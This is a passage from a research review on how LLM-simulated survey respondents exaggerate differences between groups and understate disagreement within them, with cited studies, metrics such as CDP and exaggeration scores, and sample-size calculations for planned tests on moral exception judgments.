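Group membership can explain too much of the variance because the gap between groups is too wide or because the members of each group agree with each other too much. The second problem, called flattening, raises $\eta^2$ even when the gap is right.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured the two separately. They gave three 2026 models the demographics, party and ideology of real Americans. The table shows results for a survey on issues such as climate and taxes, as multiples of the human figures.

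| Model | Gap between Democrats and Republicans | Standard deviation within parties | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

Qwen and Gemma exaggerated the gap between parties by similar amounts, but party explained more of the variance in Gemma's answers because its simulated Democrats and Republicans varied less among themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol greatly exaggerated the gap and also made members of the same party much too similar. As a rough illustration, suppose party explains 10% of the variance in people's answers. Only widening the gap as much as GPT-6.1 Sol did would raise that to about 36%. Only reducing the variation within parties as much as it did would raise it to about 40%. Doing both would raise it to about 77%.

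Bang and colleagues also compared two separate, equally sized samples of real people. Party explained between 1.01 and 1.20 times as much variance in one sample as in the other, so chance accounts for very little of the models' excess. A comparison like this would have shown how much of Chen and colleagues' smaller effects was real.

Researchers should check each trait separately, because a model can exaggerate one difference and understate another. In the study of Instagram videos, Shrestha and colleagues found that Gemini and Qwen both predicted higher ratings from younger viewers than from older ones, although the real age groups didn't differ significantly. Among real viewers, women gave higher ratings than men, and both models understated that difference. Averaging over age and gender could have made the models look accurate.

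### Differences between countries

Many validation studies score each group separately by how far its simulated answers are from its real ones. Such a score doesn't distinguish an exaggerated difference between groups from one that is too small. Suppose again that 80% of one group and 60% of the other accept an exception. One simulation predicts 70% for both groups, and another predicts 90% and 50%. Both are wrong by 10 points for each group, but the first removes the gap and the second doubles it.

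Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, designed a measure that detects both errors. For each question, they average the countries' answer distributions and calculate how far each country is from that average. They then compare the result for simulated data with the result for real data:

$$\text{CD} = \frac{1}{|Q||C|}\sum_{q}\sum_{c} D_{\text{JS}}(p_{c,q}\,\|\,\bar p_q), \qquad \text{CDP} = \frac{\text{CD}_{\text{synthetic}}}{\text{CD}_{\text{human}}}$$

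Here $p_{c,q}$ is the distribution of answers to question $q$ in country $c$, and $\bar p_q$ is the average over countries. There are $|Q|$ questions and $|C|$ countries. $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The simulated countries are too similar if the CDP is below 100% and too different if it is above 100%. Chae and colleagues call excessive similarity "flattening", although it concerns differences between countries, not between people in the same country.

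CDP percentages look larger than the gaps they are based on. If two groups go from 80% and 60% to 100% and 40%, the gap between them triples, but the CDP is about 1,340%.

Chae and colleagues altered real answers from six countries in the World Values Survey to find out how much ordinary distance scores miss. Removing every difference between the countries moved the data from the original by only 9.3% of a typical simulation's error. Making each country's departure from the average 1.5 times as large moved the data by 3.9%, but raised the CDP to 254%. Language models' other errors are so large that either change would barely affect a distance score.

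They then tested four open models on that survey and on a personality questionnaire, with three kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | CDP |
|---|---|
| The country only | 184–501% |
| A one-line persona, expanded into a character profile | 44–99% |
| A long list of personal attributes | 14–59% |

The long list was the best prompt by Jensen–Shannon distance in six of the eight combinations of model and survey. A researcher who relied on that score would usually have chosen the prompt that removed most of the differences between countries.

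Detailed personas may not always have this effect. Chae and colleagues drew the attributes without regard to country, so simulated Kenyans and Germans had the same mix of religions and political views. Prompts based on real respondents wouldn't have this problem. The country-only prompt asked how "an average human being" from that country would answer, which probably discouraged disagreement within countries. When nearly all simulated Australians give one answer and nearly all simulated Indians give the next one on the scale, the divergence is large even though the average answers are close.

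CDP also doesn't measure the direction of a difference. Two countries could swap places without changing the score, so a researcher needs to check separately that the right country is stricter.

### Caricature in written answers

The first formal test for caricature in simulated respondents used written comments instead of ratings. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 write 100 comments for each combination of a persona and a topic, such as a nonbinary person commenting on health. For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote comments on each topic as "a person", and comments as each persona with no topic given.

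The test produces two scores. The individuation score measures whether a persona's comments can be distinguished from those of "a person". Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two apart and measured its accuracy on comments it hadn't seen. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the persona made no detectable difference. A high score alone doesn't show caricature, because real groups may also write differently about a topic.

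The exaggeration score shows whether the persona has crowded out the topic. Cheng and colleagues represented the comments as points in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. They drew an axis through it from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona, and calculated

$$E = \frac{s_{\text{persona, topic}} - s_{\text{topic}}}{s_{\text{persona}} - s_{\text{topic}}}$$

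where $s$ is how closely a set of comments points towards the persona's end of the axis. A score of 0 means that the comments resemble anyone's comments on the topic. A score of 1 means that they resemble what the persona writes when there is no topic.

All 15 personas were distinguishable on average. In a simulated online forum, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. For example, when the topic was computers and electronics, GPT-4 had the nonbinary persona write mostly about identity. General topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, so caricature may be less of a problem in stories about a specific situation, such as one person waiting in a queue.

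The test doesn't use human comments, so it can't show whether the simulated groups differ more than the real ones. It can also miss stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored low even though some of its comments expressed delight with a new vacuum cleaner. A study of exception judgments could apply the test to the reasons models give for their verdicts, but it would still need human verdicts to tell whether the differences between groups were too large.

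### What might cause caricature

Training text may be one cause of exaggerated differences between groups. Online text rarely records who wrote it, and when it mentions a group, the writer is often an outsider. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that models therefore tend to describe groups as outsiders see them. They compared answers from four 2023 models with answers from members of each group speaking for themselves and from outsiders imitating those members.

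When asked what life in America is like for their group, the models' White, nonbinary and visually impaired personas gave answers closer to outsiders' imitations than to real members' answers on most measures. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" often brought the answers closer to those of real members. This fits the explanation, because text is more often linked to its author's name than to the author's race. The evidence is indirect because Wang and colleagues didn't examine the training data. They also found no such pattern when personas judged whether a message was toxic, which resembles judging a broken rule more than describing one's life does.

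Models may also learn exaggerations that are common among people. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models to estimate Democrats' and Republicans' positions. They described each estimate for Republicans as

$$\text{estimate} = R + \gamma\,(R - D)$$

where $R$ and $D$ are the real averages for Republicans and Democrats. If $\gamma$ is 0, the estimate is correct, and if it is 1, the estimate overshoots by the whole real gap. On questions from an American election survey, the average $\gamma$ was between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models and 0.44 for people. This suggests that models enlarge an exaggeration people already make. However, the questions asked for the position of each party, while the real averages came from its supporters. Parties can be more extreme than their supporters, so some of the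 apparent exaggeration may be accurate.

On a questionnaire about moral principles, $\gamma$ was positive for five of the six models. The exaggeration was clearest for loyalty and authority, and small for harm. If exception judgments show the same pattern, a model might exaggerate conservatives' respect for a camp's rules more than it distorts their concern for a child being attacked by a bee.

Naming only one trait in the prompt may also exaggerate differences. In the Moral Machine study, GPT-4o gave sharply different answers when told only that it was conservative or progressive, although the real groups gave nearly the same answers. But adding more traits doesn't reliably fix the problem. Chen and colleagues' American prompts listed seven attributes and Bang and colleagues' listed six, and the models still exaggerated political differences.

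How strongly the prompt states a trait seems to matter more. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built long personas from an American election survey, including demographics, ideology and interests. Respondents had rated their warmth towards various groups from 0 to 100. In the personas, a rating of 90 or more became "You love" that group, and a rating of 10 or less became "You hate" it.

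With the full persona, GPT-4o mini exaggerated the gap between respondents' warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by 15 points. Deleting the "love" and "hate" statements reduced the gap to its real size, and deleting the respondent's party as well made it too small. But deleting only those statements hardly changed how the personas judged party members' character. They still described their own side as honest and the other side as selfish almost every time. Adding an unrelated statement, "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer", didn't reduce political polarization when the personas interacted on a simulated social network.

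The prompt may also lack information about how a person differs from their group. Bang and colleagues gave each persona random but lasting departures from its party's usual views, such as being more conservative than most Democrats on climate. In Qwen's simulated population, this made the relationships between people's opinions on different issues more realistic, while adding hobbies and daily routines did not. But the departures were invented, so they can't help predict which views a real Democrat holds.

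If the real shares for each group are known, a researcher can also adjust the simulated answers to match them, as Bang and colleagues did. This removes the exaggeration, but the gap between groups then comes from the survey and is no longer a prediction by the model.

### What a test on exception judgments would need

Most of this evidence comes from opinion surveys, many of them about politics, and none of it comes from judgments about whether breaking a rule was acceptable. Political labels may distort a model's verdicts less in a story about a snack line than in a question about taxes. Models could also understate the differences between groups, since politics explains almost none of the variance in some simulated moral answers.

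A direct test would need many members of each group to judge the same stories as the models, on the same answer scale. With 100 people in each group, a measured gap of 20 percentage points (80% against 60%) has a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 32 points. With 1,000 in each group, the interval narrows to about 16 to 24. The pool survey in MoralExceptQA had only 149 participants in total, so it could reveal only a very large exaggeration.

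The stories should also vary need and harm, because a model can exaggerate how lenient a group is, how much it responds to those factors, or both. Suppose 20% of real conservatives would let someone cut in line without a good reason and 85% would if the need were urgent, while for real progressives the figures are 30% and 90%. A simulation might give conservatives 20% in both cases and get the progressives right. The gap between the groups would be correct when there is no good reason, but it would be 70 points instead of 5 when the need is urgent, because the simulated conservatives ignore need. An average over all the stories would show that the model made conservatives too strict, but not that it failed to predict when they make exceptions.

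## Checking for lost variation within groups

Even when a simulation gets the gap between two groups right, the members of each group may agree with each other much more than real people do. A persona prompt is supposed to identify people like the ten of 86 surveyed who turned the diabetic customer down, but a simulated group of 86 might contain nobody who does.

### Rules whose wording and purpose conflict

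The evidence closest to exception judgments comes from Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, an expanded version of the 2025 paper on rules whose wording conflicts with their purpose. One of their rules is a restaurant's ban on dogs, which the owner introduced to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. Each story breaks or keeps the rule's wording, and separately breaks or keeps its purpose:

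| | Purpose broken | Purpose kept |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording broken** | A customer brings an unruly dog | A blind customer brings a trained guide dog |
| **Wording kept** | A customer brings a naughty pet monkey | Some colleagues meet over dinner |

The other rules concerned vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. There were 16 stories in all, and 115 people rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the person in each story "broke the rule". This differs slightly from judging whether to allow an exception, because someone can think that the guide dog breaks the rule and should come in anyway.

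Four models available by 2024 judged the same stories in 240 separate runs each. None of the runs included a persona, so a model's answers to a story could differ only through the randomness of sampling. Researchers control this randomness with a setting called temperature. If a model gives answer $k$ a probability of $p_k$ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_m p_m^{1/T}}$$

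For example, a model that gives one answer 90% and another 10% at a temperature of 1 gives them 75% and 25% at a temperature of 2.

In an earlier study, *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight experiments with GPT-4 and three other models, choosing temperatures after only a few trial runs. The models tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly because their answers varied too little. Psychologists often express an effect as the difference between averages divided by the standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation doubles the effect even if the averages are correct. This could help explain a result that Hullman and colleagues cite from a comparison with 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, simulations produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant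 in people.

Nunes and colleagues therefore tuned the temperature. They tried ten settings for each model, measured the standard deviation of its answers to each story, and kept the setting that came closest to the human figures. The best settings ranged from 0.4 for Claude 3 Opus to 1.8 for GPT-4o. In the main experiment (Study 1A), the models' answers still varied less than people's:

| | Average standard deviation | Spread ratio | Significantly below people? |
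|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.16 | 1 | |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.70 | 0.60 | No |
| Gemini Pro | 0.70 | 0.60 | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.59 | 0.51 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.49 | Yes |

The two nonsignificant gaps don't show that Llama and Gemini matched people, because the comparison covered only a few dozen stories and these two models' spread was only slightly greater than that of the other two.

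Newer models did no better when Nunes and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3, using four versions of the instructions and two versions of the answer scale. The models' average ratings typically correlated with people's at about 0.91, but under any one version, all four models' ratings varied significantly less than people's. When the researchers pooled all the versions, only Gemini's and Qwen's ratings still varied significantly less. Some of the variation in the pooled ratings therefore came from rewording the instructions, which has nothing to do with differences between people.

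### More than a thousand personas

Without personas, nothing makes a model vary its answers as 115 different people would, so the obvious remedy is to describe different people to it. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, politics, hobbies and personality. Four were general models (Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3), and four were models trained for role play. None was a GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

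The personas took a personality test of 44 questions. Xiao and colleagues treated each set of answers as a point in a space with one dimension per question, and compared the points with those of 2,058 Americans in three ways:

- **Coverage** is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person close to them.
- **Uniformity** shows whether the simulated people are scattered naturally or bunched into a few clumps.
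- **Complexity** estimates in how many independent ways similar people differ.

Complexity is the least familiar of these, but it matters for exception judgments. If simulated respondents differed only in leniency, their answers would fall on a single scale from strict to lenient. Real people probably also differ in how much they care about need, harm or the purpose of the rule.

People scored 14.4 for complexity on the personality test, and seven of the eight models scored between 4.6 and 7.3. The eighth, MiniMax-M2-Her, scored 22.3, but its coverage was only 6%, so its answers varied in ways that real people's don't. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly improved coverage or complexity.

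The personas also judged the 131 relationship conflicts that Liu and colleagues had used, rating who was in the wrong on a five-point scale. For this task, Xiao and colleagues calculated how many of the five answers a model effectively used:

$$E = \frac{1}{\sum_{c=1}^{5} p_c^2}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of personas that chose answer $c$. $E$ is 1 if every persona gives the same answer and 5 if all five answers are equally common. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 1.20, the value of $E$ when about 91% of personas give one answer and the rest all give the same second answer. On 17 of the 131 conflicts, all 1,144 of its personas gave the same answer. The other models averaged between 1.83 and 4.27.

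The moral task had no human reference, so we can't tell from it how much the answers should have varied. But these conflicts had divided people evenly, so complete agreement among the personas is almost certainly wrong. Such agreement can look accurate, because a model that answered 3, the midpoint of the scale, for every persona would match people's average exactly.

A high score isn't necessarily good either. CoSER-Llama-8B, one of the role-play models, had the highest average on the moral task, 4.27, which means it used all five answers almost equally often. On the personality test, the same model answered "neither agree nor disagree" 84% of the time. Its moral verdicts might reflect 1,144 different outlooks, or they might be close to random.

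### Lasting differences and random noise

Suppose 70% of a simulated population accepts a broken rule. In one version, 70% of the personas always accept it and the others never do. In another, every persona has a 70% chance of accepting it. Both versions produce the same spread of answers, but the personas differ from one another only in the first. If the researcher asks everyone again, nobody in the first version changes their answer, while about 42% of the personas in the second do.

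Bang and colleagues tested for this difference using political surveys that had questioned the same people twice. In one survey, people's answers switched sides of the scale's midpoint 8.1% of the time when they were asked again ten days later. The researchers tried to make Qwen3.8-27B's simulated respondents more varied by raising the temperature, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, or adding life stories. Those respondents switched sides 15 to 18% of the time. When the researchers made them answer more consistently, the relationships between their opinions became less realistic again. Most kinds of Gemma persona switched less often than people did, so the problem depends on the model.

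Nunes and colleagues tuned the temperature, which was a sensible way to check whether a poor setting explained the lack of variety. But tuning can't produce simulated individuals, even if it matches the spread of human answers exactly.

The self-introductions in *The Chameleon's Limit* show the same problem in written text. Each persona introduced itself three times. For MiniMax-M2-Her, differences between personas accounted for only 17% of the variation in features such as vocabulary and emotional words. The rest was variation among introductions by the same persona.

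### Groups defined by identity

Wang and colleagues, who found that some personas sound more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members, also looked for flattening. Their study had 3,200 participants and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age, disability, and combinations of race and gender. For each open question and group, they compared 100 answers from members with 100 from each of four models.

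The test for flattening measured how much answers within each group differed in wording, meaning and overall position. On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than real group members' answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of five possible positions in 100 answers. The models' nonbinary personas often complained that people ignored their pronouns, while real nonbinary participants also described misconceptions about which pronouns they use.

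The design of the comparison caused some of this flattening. The 100 participants in a group had different jobs, families and beliefs, but the model received the same short instruction 100 times. A fairer test would have given each simulated member some individual details, as *The Chameleon's Limit* did.

Wang and colleagues only partly explain flattening when they say that training on text rewards models for predicting the most likely words. The usual training measure, cross-entropy, is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real ones. If 70% of writers say one thing and 30% another, the best prediction is 70/30, which preserves the disagreement. A more likely cause is later training that makes a chatbot favour certain kinds of answer, which Wang and colleagues suspect in the GPT models. But that can't be the whole explanation either, because a model trained on data with the moralising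 answers removed also gave flatter answers than people did.

They tried three remedies:

- **Higher temperature.** At 1.4, GPT-4's answers contained as many unusual word combinations as people's, but only because some of the text had become nonsense. Its answers still varied less in meaning.
- **Names instead of labels.** Besides making some personas sound more like real members, names reduced stereotyped wording in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), as did prompts written as interviews, although most differences between prompts were modest. Neither result shows that names restore normal disagreement within a group.
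- **Personas without demographics.** Descriptions based on hobbies, personality types or even star signs produced at least as wide a range of ideas as demographic ones. The researchers compared these answers only with other model answers, so the remedy may help with brainstorming but isn't shown to reproduce human variety.

### Adding information about the individual

A fuller demographic profile may make a model's answers more typical of a group. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven models the profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents. They counted how often a model's answers were closer to the typical answers of the respondent's group than the respondent's own answers were. A randomly chosen member of the same group would be closer about half the time. GPT-5.1 was closer 81% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 83% of the time.

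These percentages don't necessarily mean that the models predicted poorly. If a researcher knows only someone's age, education, job and region, the best guess about their answers is close to what is typical for such people. But treating these guesses as a simulated population is misleading, because the answers of real group members are much further from the typical answer.

Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profiles with invented conversations in which a person with that background asked for career or investment advice. GPT-5.1's answers then followed the group less closely, as its figure fell from 81% to 32%. But the correlation between its answers and each person's real answers also fell, from 0.61 to between 0.54 and 0.57, below the 0.58 it achieved with no information about the person.

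Examples of a person's own behaviour may work better. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared people's free associations with those of a GPT model. The model's simulated people were most alike when it had only a persona. They were less alike when it also had information about how the individual had behaved, but still more alike than real people. The paper attributes this to the architecture of language models, but the result shows only that this kind of prompt wasn't enough. Digital twins, which have far more information about each person, can also stay too close to typical answers.

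In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a model trained on real answers from an earlier round of a survey could predict which new questions would produce the most varied answers, but it still underestimated how much they varied. A model like that might predict which stories about broken rules would divide people, but not how evenly.

### Why politics matters too much in some studies and hardly at all in another

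In *The Chameleon's Limit*, a persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variance in moral verdicts, hardly more than the roughly 0.26% expected by chance with four political categories and 1,144 personas. But Chen and colleagues found that politics explained up to 69% of the variance in some simulated survey answers, and Liu and colleagues found that politics and personality had the strongest effects on the same 131 conflicts.

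| | Chen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Survey questions on topics such as gender roles and banks | 131 relationship conflicts | The same 131 conflicts |
| Traits in the prompt | 7 in the American survey | 6 | 26 |
| Models | Two Claude models from 2025 and 2026, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 up to 32B and four role-play models |
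| Effect of politics | Up to 69% of the variance | One of the two strongest traits | At most 0.5% of the variance |

The two studies of relationship conflicts may not disagree, because politics can be one of the strongest influences on verdicts even if all the influences are weak. Liu and colleagues tested whether the average verdicts of political groups differed by a statistically significant amount, but didn't report how much of the variance politics explained. If all 500 of their personas judged all 131 conflicts, there were 65,500 verdicts. With that many, a difference of 0.1 points between two halves of the personas would easily be significant but explain less than 0.2% of the variance.

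These results differ from the survey results, but probably not just because one political label got lost among 25 other details. The long prompts didn't stop the models from using other traits. The same personas also included a rating of low, neutral or high for traits such as agreeableness, and these ratings had an enormous effect on the personality test. For Qwen3-32B, personas labelled "high" scored on average 13.7 standard deviations above those labelled "low". If real people's scores follow a bell curve, the top third averages only about four standard deviations above the bottom third (using the spread within each third). Qwen3-32B therefore greatly exaggerated the personality traits on one task and ignored politics on another, with the same 26 attributes in the prompt.

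The choice of models explains some of the gap. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, and in Chen and colleagues' American survey it typically exaggerated group differences less than the other models did. Politics explained 0.4% of the variance in its verdicts on the conflicts. Larger models might have used the political label more.

The task is probably the most important difference. A question about gender roles has an answer that people commonly associate with conservatives, and a question about agreeableness nearly repeats the trait in the prompt. It's much less obvious what a conservative would think about two friends arguing over a visit. Xiao and colleagues also told the models to judge each conflict as an "impartial, third-person observer", which may have discouraged them from using the persona's politics.

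Nobody has tested these explanations separately. A direct test would give one model the same conflicts with 1, 6 and 26 traits in the prompt, with and without the instruction to be impartial. It would also need verdicts from real people whose politics are known, because politics may have little effect on how people judge these conflicts, in which case 0.5% could be close to the true figure.

If the result depends on the task, exception judgments could produce both. A model might greatly exaggerate the difference between conservatives and progressives in a story about protesters blocking a road, but predict no political difference in one about a snack line.

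### How caricature and flattening occur together

A single story can also produce both errors. Suppose two groups of equal size rate the acceptability of breaking a rule on a seven-point scale:

| | First group's average | Second group's average | Standard deviation within each group | Overall standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4.2 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| Simulation | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.12 |

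The simulated groups are five times as far apart as the real ones (caricature), and members within each group differ from each other only a third as much as in the real groups (flattening). The overall spread ratio is 0.74, which looks like a moderate loss of variety because the exaggerated gap between groups hides much of the missing disagreement within them.

With yes/no answers, caricature can cause flattening directly, because pushing a group towards complete agreement leaves fewer dissenters. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other accept the exception, and a model exaggerates these shares to 90% and 10%, the variance within each group falls from 0.24 to 0.09.

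Researchers should therefore calculate the spread ratio within each group, separately for leniency and sensitivity. Sensitivity requires extra care because randomness in each person's answers can look like differences between people. Suppose each respondent gives yes/no verdicts on 16 stories, half of them with urgent need. The standard error of each person's estimated sensitivity is then about $4/\sqrt{16} = 1$. If real sensitivities have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the estimates will be about $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} = 1.4$. A simulation in which every persona has the same sensitivity, but answers about as randomly as the respondents do, will still produce estimates with a standard deviation of about 1. Its spread ratio will come out at about $1/1.4 = 0.7$ when it should be 0.

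Asking each persona about the same stories many times removes most of this noise from the simulated answers. For people, a statistical model can estimate the noise and subtract it, especially if they judge some stories twice. The data from Nunes and colleagues would be a good place to start, because each participant judged 16 stories about four rules. A researcher could estimate how much each person cares about a rule's wording and its purpose, then check whether simulated respondents differ from one another on both as much as people do.

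## Checking whether accuracy is equal across groups

Suppose 90% of one group and 60% of another would let the diabetic customer go first. A model given both exact shares, and no other information about the respondents, is most accurate if it predicts "yes" for everyone. It will be right about 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. The 30-point gap arises because people in the second group disagree with each other more. It can look like bias against them even though the model has made no mistake about either group.

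Log loss has the same problem. A model that predicts exactly the right probabilities has a log loss of 0.325 for the first group and 0.673 for the second. Equal accuracy can mislead too. If a model is 75% accurate for both groups, its accuracy is 15 points below that of always answering "yes" in the first group and 15 points above it in the second.

### Scoring each group against its own baseline and ceiling

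A fairer comparison measures, for each group, what fraction of the gap between the majority baseline and the ceiling the model closes. Each group needs its own ceiling and a baseline based on that group's majority answer to each story.

To estimate the ceiling $C_g$ for a group $g$, a researcher can ask some yes/no questions twice and record the share of answers that stay the same, $r_g$. If each person has a usual answer and departs from it at random, equally often for everyone, an answer stays the same when both replies are usual or both are lapses. So $r_g = C_g^2 + (1-C_g)^2$, which gives

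$$C_g = \frac{1+\sqrt{2r_g-1}}{2}$$

With invented figures for the two groups:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 90% | 60% |
| Answers repeated on a retest | 92% | 76% |
| Ceiling | 96% | 86% |
| Model's accuracy | 91% | 70% |
| Share of the possible improvement | 17% | 38% |

The model is 21 points less accurate for the second group, but it captures more of what distinguishes that group's members from each other. However, the adjusted score is sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the baseline is close to the ceiling. One more point of accuracy in the first group would double its score, so a study should also report the baseline, ceiling and accuracy.

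The majority answer used as the baseline should come from people outside the test. If it comes from the test sample itself, then in a sample of five people from an evenly divided group, it will match 69% of them on average by chance, which makes the model look worse for small groups. A low ceiling also needs checking, because a group may answer inconsistently when the wording confuses them. Adjusting for the ceiling would then avoid blaming the model but hide a fault in the survey.

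### Which people digital twins predict best

In the mega-study of digital twins, Peng and colleagues found what they call representation bias. For each twin, they averaged how close its answers came to the real person's, then trained a statistical model to predict that average from the 14 demographic questions. Changing one trait at a time in this model let them partly separate education from income.

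The twins were more accurate for people with more education and those with higher incomes. Accuracy was highest for political moderates and lowest for the very liberal and the very conservative. It also peaked among people who attend religious services once or twice a month, and was lowest among those who never go or go weekly. Peng and colleagues show these gaps in charts without listing their sizes, and they don't adjust them for each group's baseline or consistency.

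The accuracy measure may help explain the pattern for politics. If every twin answered 4 on a seven-point scale, a twin would score 1 for a person who also answered 4, but only 0.5 for a person who answered 1 or 7. Twins whose answers cluster near the middle would therefore be more accurate for moderates, if moderates choose the middle more often. That would be a real failure by the twins, because the prompt included each person's politics.

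Education may matter for a different reason. The twins usually got factual questions right and behaved more rationally than people did, which could make their answers closer to those of better-educated participants. Peng and colleagues suggest that the models' training data represent some groups better than others, but they haven't tested that explanation. Less consistent answers from some groups could also produce part of the gap.

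In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did compare the gaps with people's own consistency. They interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and gave them the same set of surveys twice, two weeks apart. In a 2026 revision of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey. It was right 60.4% of the time with demographics alone and 72.8% with the interview and other survey answers. Always giving the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time.

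The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best- and worst-predicted groups for each trait. The last column shows the same difference for how often people repeated their own answers.

| Trait | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

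With the fuller descriptions, all three accuracy gaps were similar to or smaller than the gaps in consistency. Some of the apparent bias in raw accuracy may therefore come from people changing their answers. But the comparison leaves out each group's majority baseline, and the group with the lowest accuracy may not be the one with the lowest consistency, even when the two gaps are the same size.

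Fuller descriptions didn't narrow every gap. The gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and interviews without the survey answers widened the racial gap by 1.8 points. Gender made a difference of at most 0.8 points.

The gap between the best and worst group also grows with the number of groups, even if the model is equally accurate for all of them. With equally large groups, chance alone produces an average gap of 1.1 times the standard error of one group's accuracy for two groups, and 2.3 times for five. Park and colleagues checked this for personality tests and economic games by shuffling the group labels, and most of the real gaps were no larger than the shuffled ones.

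Studies disagree about which political groups models predict worst. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reports that AI estimates have represented Republican views less well than Democratic ones, whereas the mega-study found the lowest accuracy at both political extremes. None of these studies used exception judgments, so the groups that models predict worst may be different when people judge broken rules.

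### Whom models resemble when the prompt names no group

Without a persona, a model's answers still fit some people better than others. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, looked for this pattern in GPT-4o and Claude, using ratings of how polite or offensive short texts were. They compared prompts with no description of a person, prompts with real demographics, and "placebo" prompts with irrelevant details such as a house number or star sign. The placebo prompts show how much the answers change just because the prompt is longer and describes someone.

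Naming gender, race and age notably affected the ratings, an effect that earlier studies had not found. Schäfer and colleagues also cite Sun and colleagues, who found that most models' judgments were closer to those of White participants than to those of Asian or Black participants.

A newer comparison covers 26 models from 2024 and 2025. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, surveyed 500 people. About half said what would be reasonable in 25 legal situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The other half gave the ideal amount. The questions ask where people draw a line, but the answers aren't exception judgments because the questions mention no broken rule. Each model answered every question 20 times without a persona.

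The models' answers were usually close to people's typical answers but varied much less. For the landlord, nearly every model answer was 24 hours. To compare groups, Patel and colleagues put all 25 questions on a common scale and scored how closely the models' pattern of answers matched people's, with 1 meaning the same pattern.

| Group closer to the models | Similarity | Comparison group | Similarity |
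|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.702 | Women | 0.695 |
| White | 0.702 | Not White | 0.686 |
| 45 and over | 0.706 | 18 to 44 | 0.691 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 0.706 | Less education | 0.687 |

According to the paper, all four differences are small and highly significant, but the significance is misleading. Patel and colleagues created artificial respondents by drawing an answer to each question at random from everyone in a group. Judging by their test statistics, they created about 10,000 per group, although only about 250 real people had answered the questions. Drawing more artificial respondents makes the test more sensitive without adding information about people, so the test can't show that the differences would appear in a new sample.

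Like raw accuracy, the similarity score falls when members of a group disagree more with each other. The human groups hardly differed in their answers. Men gave higher figures than women for a fair interest rate and for the price of a demonstration permit, and more educated people gave higher figures for lawyers' fees. The other 22 questions showed no significant difference by gender, race, age or education. The survey didn't ask about politics.

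### How many respondents a fair comparison needs

Suppose a model is right about 75% of one group and 70% of another, and the researcher has one answer from each person. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. That comes to about 1,250 per group, or 2,500 in total. If one group makes up only 5% of the population and the researcher samples at random, the total rises to about 13,800.

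Asking each person about several stories reduces these numbers. With $m$ stories each, the researcher needs only a fraction of the people:

$$\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}$$

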